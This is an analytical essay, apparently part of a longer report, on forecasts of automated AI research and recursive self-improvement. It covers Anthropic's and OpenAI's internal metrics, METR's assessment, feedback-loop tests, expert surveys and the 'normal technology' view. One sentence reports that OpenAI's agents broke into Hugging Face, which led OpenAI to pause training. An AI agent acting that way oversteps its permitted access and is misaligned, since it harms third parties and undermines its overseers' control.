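The AI Futures Project moved its dates in November 2026 because of evidence from inside Anthropic. People who work at the AI companies see far more of that evidence, and some have published their own forecasts, the two most specific of which are for 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that by the end of that year an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

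### Two forecasts with different thresholds

Clark published his forecast on 4 May 2026 in his newsletter, *Import AI*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he means a system that can train a more powerful successor with no human involved, and he gives a 30% chance of one by 2027. If that means by the end of 2027, his forecast gives 2028 alone the same 30% chance as the whole period before it, and the median falls around August 2028. If 2028 begins without such a system, the chance that one arrives during the year is 43% on his figures (30 ÷ 70). He told Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that he expected the trend to speed up, if anything.

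Clark's forecast is about what a system could do. If a company had such a system but never let it work alone, outsiders would struggle to tell whether he had been right. He also leaves the speed of takeoff open, since a system could build its successor without human help and still take as long as people do.

OpenAI's date is a target, so it does not show how likely the company thinks success is. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Sam Altman set two deadlines in October 2025: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first deadline. It defines a "research intern" as a system that works on clearly specified research problems under human direction and can handle some problems that would take a skilled researcher several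 days. It does not say how often the system has to succeed.

The automated researcher is meant to advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as intended) under human supervision. This is an easier threshold to meet than Clark's, which allows no human involvement.

The trends in task length described earlier give a rough check on the second deadline. If task length doubles every four months, it would grow from three working days to about 68, or three months of work, in the 18 months between the deadlines. If it doubles every seven months, it would reach only 18 days. Many whole research projects could be completed in 68 working days, but few in 18. Both estimates assume that OpenAI's systems already handle three-day tasks reliably, which the company's own data make doubtful.

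### What the companies count

Clark based his case mainly on public benchmarks such as SWE-bench. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* cites another, in which an AI system must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But the essay concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and it then gives figures from inside the company.

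One of these is the share of code that AI writes, which is 80% at Anthropic according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Both figures come from the company, and they are hard to reconcile. If output grew eightfold and people still write a fifth of it, they write 1.6 times as much code per day as was merged in 2024, even though they are supposed to be handing the work over to AI. The two figures probably count different code or cover different months.

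Research also speeds up less than the increase in code suggests, because other steps remain slow. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. If writing code took 40% of a project's time (an invented share) and became eight times as fast, the project would take 65% as long as before, so research would be only about 1.5 times as fast.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which measures AI's role in the company's research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision. Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research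 and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports that the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor its key metrics. Until they do, readers cannot tell whether the models rate AI's contribution too generously. If the models were equally generous in both months, that could not explain the whole rise. But the rise may still exaggerate how much AI improved, because if many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest gain in ability could have moved them all to AL4.

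The index supports OpenAI's forecast better than Clark's. The odds that Claude led a given piece of work rose at least 35-fold in six months, and another rise of that size would take the share of work it led above 90% by February 2027. An automated researcher under human supervision corresponds roughly to AL4, so if this trend continued, it would suggest that OpenAI's date of March 2028 is too late. Clark's threshold requires AL5, and the measure for that level has stayed at zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

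OpenAI's published figures are mostly about agents, AI systems that use software tools to work through a task by themselves. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, they ran for less total time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. The 3.1 figure includes time agents spend on hopeless ideas, and eWeek points out that it measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

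The computing power a company diverts to its agents is better evidence of their value. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July statement from OpenAI that the share of research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips that run agents are not available for experiments, so OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth it. But the share must have been 1% or less before it grew, and OpenAI did not publish the current share.

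OpenAI also examined how agents did on the tasks researchers gave them. It used an automated classifier to judge whether each attempt between January and July had succeeded and to estimate how long the task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose, but a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours. OpenAI excluded attempts whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed many of the open-ended ones. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

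These results are a poor match for a "research intern" that can do several days' work, unless the human direction in the definition includes frequent correction. Still, a researcher who corrects an agent twice during an eight-hour task may save most of a day. Attendance fell in 2026 at sessions that several OpenAI teams held to help researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably not rise as fast as its measures of agent use.

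Other tests measure skill. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The companies' technical reports also show AI systems beating people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster. On complex debugging, the systems had low success rates. Optimisation suits AI because each attempt gets a score that can be compared with the last, but much of the work of training a new model gives no such score.

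### What staff report and what a trial found

The largest claims about speed come from surveys of employees. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and according to gentic.news the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview. By October, staff who used the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into answering the informal polls and because individual productivity gains do not translate directly into equal gains for the company.

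METR had learned from its own 2025 trial to distrust such answers. Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers and randomly assigned each of 246 real tasks to be done with or without access to AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't show how today's much better models affect speed, but it is still a reason to doubt that people can judge the effect by introspection.

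Technical workers surveyed by METR in May 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, far below the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. Anthropic's staff may have better models and more practice, or they may have more reason to be enthusiastic.

The same month, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI research, and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR criticized the size of the staff survey, the coarseness of its questions and how Anthropic had framed them. It also said Anthropic had neglected the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. This last criticism applies to any forecast that, like Clark's, considers only the point at which humans are no longer involved.

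### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the only one of these measurements made by outsiders with access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

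METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. On these figures, AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2), the same factor the AI Futures Project used.

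A 12-fold speedup for individuals is compatible with a 1.7-fold speedup for the company. If AI made 45% of the research process 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would go 1.7 times as fast. The staff would then be right about the tasks they had in mind, and wrong only if they thought the entire company had sped up as much. Their answers may also have been too high.

METR's doubling is uncertain for more than the statistical reasons given earlier. Infobae reports that METR thought progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. The benchmarks also consist of easily checked tasks and may overstate improvement on other tasks. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may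 have been too low, which would make the acceleration at Anthropic smaller than it appears, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do, which would leave the acceleration intact.

Anthropic had published estimates of at least 1.5 in September, with Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 with Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it also had data on newer internal models. Zvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the evidence from public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Outsiders who track only released models may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

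METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it said it was not confident in that conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the relevant analysis. Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, saying that explaining what drives the acceleration would help other companies go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish a report in the following weeks with its own analysis, including its position under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

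### The 15% test

A faster pace does not show that the feedback loop can sustain itself. AI might double the speed of research once without speeding it up further, or progress might depend on ever more chips and staff. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues proposed a test to distinguish these cases using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

The loop has three links. Research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms raise the capability of AI, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if

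(returns to research effort) × (capability gained from algorithms) × (research effort gained from capability) > 1

The first term is the r of the software feedback-loop model. Cunningham and colleagues take it to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They take the second from the relation between training computation and scores across many models, which gives 6.5 points on the index for every increase in computation by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). A 1% improvement in algorithms then adds 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by at least 1%, so one full point has to raise it by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

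Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Under this model, the company would therefore have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

Nobody has measured the third term, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from what staff say. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI in engineering. Staff later reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point over the 16 points (ln 4 ÷ 16). This is below 15%, which suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough.

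The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs, as the table shows. Its percentages compound continuously.

| Change to the inputs | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Staff gain is twofold, the top of METR's survey | 15% | 4% |
| Staff gain is fourfold, but labour counts for a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 17% |
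| Algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year instead of threefold | 23% | 9% |

Two of these changes reverse the result, and both are plausible. The threefold rate covers only pretraining, while published estimates that include every stage of development range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year. Gains have probably also come faster in recent models than in early ones. If so, an average over 16 points understates the loop's current strength. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

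Other changes make the loop weaker. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it measures only the output of people, while research also depends on computing power. Research effort may also have grown by much more than threefold if OpenAI's 100-fold expansion of coding agents is typical. The estimate also mixes models, since the fourfold gain is for Mythos Preview while the 16 points run up to Opus 4.8.

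A 12-fold gain over the same 16 points would just pass the test (ln 12 ÷ 16 is 15.5%). Anthropic's staff reported that gain in October, although for a newer model that presumably scores higher. It is hard to justify using the earlier poll to argue that the loop is too weak while dismissing the later one. It would be better to measure the effect directly than to trust either poll. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomised trials, and ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI.

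### Naam's objections, and agents that attempt whole projects

Naam reached a more sceptical conclusion the same month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He calculated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Cunningham and colleagues' test gives a similar answer when it uses METR's survey instead of Anthropic's. With METR's gains of 1.4 to 2 times, the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

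Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. He argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that further progress will need exponentially more money and computing power. He also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

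METR's report appeared two months later and weakens the last of these reasons, at least for Anthropic. The point about OpenAI's data remains more convincing, but it casts doubt on AI's autonomy, not on the speed of research. METR found that the pace of research at Anthropic had roughly doubled, even though people were still in charge and AI mainly assisted them. If automating short tasks can have that effect, the need for human supervision does not by itself keep progress slow.

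The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find diminishing returns: AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the last. The feedback model already assumes that ideas get harder to find, so rising cost alone does not rule out an intelligence explosion. That depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than the difficulty rises, which they conclude is less likely than enthusiasts suppose. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly became very good, since both reward working persistently through many overlooked possibilities. But mathematicians can check a proof without a data centre, whereas researchers need one to find out whether a promising idea about training works at full scale.

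Cunningham and colleagues raise the related difficulty that an agent left to optimise a program quickly finds the easy improvements, and each later one takes more effort. Cunningham and Manish Shetty had modelled this as picking apples. Early gains from automated research might therefore be a poor guide to later ones.

Few studies have tested whether AI can do research from beginning to end. In a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, involving more than 100 language-technology researchers, AI-generated research ideas rated highly against human ones, but coming up with an idea is only the first step of a project. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, a paper from early 2026, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had AI systems attempt four research projects autonomously and found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. Four attempts are too few to give a failure rate, and the models have since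 improved, but the result fits OpenAI's finding that agents need more human steering as tasks become more complex.

### Restrictions and the 2028 dates

Both forecasts also depend on whether companies and governments allow the work to continue. OpenAI calls its date a goal that it will pursue only if it can preserve human control. In the summer of 2026 it paused part of its training after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Local opposition is another obstacle. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

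If a company restricts only its most capable model, the delay to the dates may be smaller than one would expect, because the company can still use most of its chips for research. On 7 August OpenAI limited its Astra models to more secure research systems, because early evidence suggested that the models might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall, and the total hardly changed. These figures cover only one week, and work on weaker models may contribute less to an automated researcher.

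## What experts and forecasting platforms expect

AI researchers outside Anthropic and OpenAI, as a group, expect slower change than those companies' forecasts for 2028 imply. Pooled estimates from surveys, standing panels and open forecasting platforms put the arrival of something like human-level AI anywhere from the early 2030s to the end of the century. Much of that spread comes from how the question is worded and who is asked.

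### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round. The main question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents disregard work in which being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and judge only whether machines could do the rest, not whether anyone would use them. According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, they also assume that nothing seriously disrupts science in the meantime.

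The table gives the year in which the pooled answers reach a 50% chance. The last column is for a separate question about when machines could take over every occupation.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

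The first two rounds went to authors at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), went to authors from six publication venues, so some of the 12-year jump since 2022 could reflect a different mix of people.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes the latest survey round. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the six venues. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, 21 months after the fieldwork, so the 2042 date predates Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all later models.

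Each of these dates is the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves crosses 50%, not a typical respondent's answer. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves, 1,714 of them in 2023. If half the respondents were certain of 2035 and the other half of 2085, the average would stay at 50% for the fifty years in between, and a few changed minds could move the published date by decades.

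### Tasks, occupations and the order of questions

The pooled answers put machines that can do every occupation 56 years after machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the gap was 69 years. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asks whether researchers really expect such machines to exist, and to do AI research, for two human generations before they can take over every job.

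Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they noted that the survey leads up to the two questions differently. The question about tasks comes by itself. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimate dates for several particular jobs and then think of one that machines will take over especially late. The late date already in their minds probably pulls their next answer towards it, an effect called anchoring. Thinking about a surgeon's whole job may also remind people of difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. In that case, 2098 could be a more considered answer than 2042, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it as an error.

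Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year in which the chance reaches 50% and others for the chance by a given year, and the second form has tended to produce later forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, counts such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. In the AI Impacts surveys, eight years of progress in AI brought the forecast date for AI to perform every task forward by 19 years, but asking about occupations instead of tasks pushes it back by 56.

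### What respondents said about an intelligence explosion

Survey respondents also considered the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that 53% of respondents in 2023 thought this at least 50% likely.

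That figure is weaker evidence for an explosion than it seems, because it includes everyone who chose the middle option, about an even chance. The question also asks whether the argument is broadly correct, so a researcher who didn't expect AI to take over research until 2100 could still agree with it.

The answer also fits badly with the dates for occupations. At ten times the ordinary speed, the 69 years between the dates for every task and every occupation would shrink to about seven. Many respondents seem to have answered each question without considering what their answer implied for the others.

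### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

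In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If this happens, the median date is 2050, which implies roughly a 40% overall chance by 2050.

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
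| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The claim that "experts expect AGI in 2050" therefore omits a condition. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This is approximate, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

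The AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence is about 15 years earlier than the panel's date, which is odd because high-level machine intelligence covers physical work and has to be cheaper than people, making it harder to reach in most respects. However, AI Impacts requires only that it be feasible, while the panel requires a commercial product and the agreement of its members. Those differences might explain a few years of the gap, and the rest probably comes from who answered and how carefully they read the definition.

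Under a looser definition of AGI, some researchers think it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. 22% thought AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. But 52% thought it needed a fundamental discovery, so at least 18% of the sample held that view while also thinking AGI already existed or would arrive within five years.

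*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Recruiting more experts would measure the average opinion more precisely but would not reduce that individual uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues also found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. The public expected slower progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts, according to Portfolio.

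Framing has also caused problems for the panel. In one early question, the institute described three scenarios for 2030 and asked panellists to predict what share of them would eventually choose each as the best match for what had happened. It first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected this in November 2025 after readers objected. Some readers also complained that even the slowest scenario assumed very capable AI, which left no option for anyone who expected less.

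### Metaculus

On the forecasting site Metaculus anyone can enter a prediction, change it later and build up a public score. Its best-known question on the subject is "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" A single system has to do four things:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and sound
- assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, using a robot
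- score at least 90% on average in a large multiple-choice examination, and at least 75% in every subject
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

A companion question about "weakly general" AI sets easier tests and doesn't involve a robot. The stronger question requires a robot to assemble a model car, which makes it a poor guide to the timing of an intelligence explosion, because AI could automate most AI research before robots can do that kind of assembly.

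The pooled median for the stronger question moved from roughly 2031 at the start of 2025 to roughly 2033 by the end of that year. The AI Futures forecasters also moved their forecasts later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. However, the people forecasting on an open site keep changing, so a pooled forecast can move even if nobody has changed their mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks named individuals for this reason.

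### Inside and outside the laboratories

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey in which experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. Only eight experts and ten superforecasters took part, so one expert's answer could noticeably shift the expert median. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, with three times as fast at the top of the range, which makes 8% look low. But that estimate covers one company and well-defined tasks.

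Interviews give a better idea of why people disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. However, researchers expressed technical doubts about explosive growth in sixteen of the transcripts.

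These counts can't be generalised to the wider research community. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found through papers on recursive self-improvement, workshops on related subjects, and personal contacts, some from a training programme in AI safety. One author devised the categories alone, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the transcripts for the main charts. The definitions also make agreement easy. The study defines an intelligence explosion as exponential growth that no longer needs people, and an automated research system as one that can "meaningfully contribute" to building leading models, which many would say existing systems already do.

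The reasons people gave are more informative than the counts. Researchers at the leading companies said that their managers encouraged discussion of recursive self-improvement, and that they had seen one objection after another turn out false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which anyone who raised the subject could look like a "crackpot", and one company researcher thought academics who raised it could lose their funding. Company researchers also said that strong believers often leave universities for the companies. Sceptics replied that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. So the two groups' medians would differ even if everyone had seen the same evidence.

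*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, traces the caution to the "AI winters", when overpromising had given the field a bad reputation. It also says that researchers now struggle to name a concrete task that AI surely won't be able to do soon. When asked, some academics say they expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long, but they otherwise seem to live as before.

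### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts for 2042 can't be checked yet, but in shorter-range forecasts that can be, groups of forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In the XPT, the 2022 tournament mentioned in connection with Cotra's model, the median superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median expert in the field gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

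Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave AI at least a 50% chance of reaching several milestones by 2028, including building a payment website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without help. AI probably reached both earlier than they predicted, given what coding agents were doing inside AI companies by 2026.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers. Among those recontacted from a 2016 survey, the pooled date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. A change in who was surveyed cannot explain the shift, because this group had also been surveyed in 2016. The later date soon looked wrong, as OpenAI released GPT-3 within a year. Yet the 2019 respondents expected many individual milestones sooner than respondents had in 2016, so they anticipated some of the progress but did not reflect it in their forecasts for high-level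 machine intelligence.

Specialists who follow the measurements closely have also underestimated AI progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for that year. By March, her numbers for software engineering already felt "much too conservative", she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

Forecasts have also overestimated progress, which in 2025 ran at about two-thirds of the pace in *AI 2027*. The latest AI Impacts date was 18 years away when respondents gave it, within the range of 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found to be common regardless of when forecasters were writing. That may be a coincidence, but the answer may also partly reflect a habit of choosing a date that is comfortably far away, rather than evidence.

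### How much weight the medians deserve

Low response rates are the most common objection to these surveys, but probably not the most serious. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that 15% of those invited took part in 2023, that the invitation did not mention risk, and that about 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so a representative sample might have given a somewhat earlier date. The question people skipped most often was when machines could do the job of an AI researcher, which is the date that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Even so, 90% of those who saw it answered.

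The larger problem is that respondents have no special skill at this kind of prediction. They know how to build AI systems, and they spend about 15 minutes on a survey that covers many other subjects. AI Impacts itself treats the results as rough estimates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists "trust the experts" as one method of forecasting and argues for explicit models instead. Critics can examine the assumptions in an explicit model, as titotal did with the *AI 2027* curve, but the AI Futures group's revisions show that modeling has not produced more stable dates.

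Changes in a median under constant wording are more useful than its level. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, and the median date by which AI could do every task has moved 19 years earlier since 2016, with most of that change after 2022. Researchers should make any revision they can foresee at once, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that they responded slowly to the evidence. It would be reasonable to move the 2042 forecast somewhat earlier for that reason, and because it is almost two years old. The adjustment should be smaller for the panel's 2026 forecasts, which are much more recent.

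The early part of each distribution also deserves more attention. Grace and colleagues' respondents, whose median was 2047, still gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. That is a high probability for such a demanding event, and it came from the broad research community rather than from company staff. These surveys are a good reason to doubt near-certainty about 2028, but they don't support ruling it out.

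## The forecast of slow change by Narayanan and Kapoor

The surveys are about when machines will be able to do people's work. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the economic and social effects will take decades to unfold, whenever that ability arrives. Arvind Narayanan leads a research team at Princeton University, and he and Sayash Kapoor had earlier written *AI Snake Oil*, a book about dubious uses of AI. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean they think AI is trivial.

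The essay came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, by coincidence, and readers have treated the two as opposites. titotal and Marcus had doubted that AI would become capable as quickly as *AI 2027* predicted, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They therefore warn readers not to treat a disappointing new model as evidence for their view or an impressive one as evidence against it. When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be pretty much like 2025.

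### Four stages between a model and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a laboratory result to a changed economy into four stages, each with its own speed limit:

- **Methods:** researchers make the underlying models more capable.
- **Products:** developers turn those capabilities into something people can use, such as a coding agent.
- **Early adoption:** individuals learn what the product is good for and change their habits.
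- **Adaptation:** organisations, training and laws change to take full advantage of it.

The last stage is the slowest. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers in July, said that it takes decades and had not really begun even in software engineering, where adoption had been fast. His main example is electricity. Factory owners first swapped their steam engines for electric generators and gained little. They took 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever a machine needed it, which let them rearrange the factory around an assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently. Narayanan thinks companies that expect AI agents to be "drop-in replacements" for employees are making the same mistake the factory owners made at first.

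The comparison has a weakness, because an electric motor could not help to redesign the factory. An AI system as capable as a good employee could help with the reorganisation, and could also take over an existing job with little need for it. Forty years is therefore a poor guide for AI that can do a worker's job, though it may be a fair one if AI remains a tool.

Narayanan cites the unreliability of AI agents as evidence that AI is still mostly a tool. If an agent always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a company can give it those tasks and keep the rest. But if it succeeds 70% of the time and may fail at any task without warning, someone has to check everything it does. His team found that none of the agent benchmarks it examined distinguished these two cases. The team then tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically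 but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Small failure rates add up over long jobs. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step job only 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the job 90% of the time. Adoption could therefore speed up suddenly once reliability passes some level, which a forecast of steady, decades-long change doesn't allow for.

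### If AI improves itself

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. They also thought that, even if achieved, it would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful systems are largely outside the systems. New medicines, for example, need clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of patients.

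By July 2026 Narayanan was asking his audience to suppose that a company achieved it within the next year. He pointed out that claiming this could mean anything from an automated search for better settings to a replacement for the hundreds of thousands of researchers whose ideas improve AI. He expected near-term gains mainly in speed and efficiency, which a computer can check, and much less in creativity, which nobody knows how to test well.

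He also accepted that AGI already exists in one sense. He thinks today's models could transform the economy without further improvement once people deal with reliability, regulation and the unwritten knowledge of each profession. He expects that to take "a couple of decades", or until the mid-2040s. Kurzweil's singularity and the latest AI Impacts date for machines that can do every task also fall in the 2040s. These are different events, but the forecasts are closer than the word "normal" suggests. A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AGI-like systems replace people in much of human endeavour within a few decades.

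The forecast is difficult to grade for two reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor call it as much a prescription as a prediction, since they want people to keep control of how they use AI. They also say it holds only until some discontinuity, and that recursive self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. If they are wrong, they expect to be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly.

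### Nordhaus's search for early signs

Economists have tried to use economic data to test whether an explosion is approaching. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale University, did so in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He used "singularity" to mean a point after which rapid improvements in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply, and he asked what an economy approaching it would look like.

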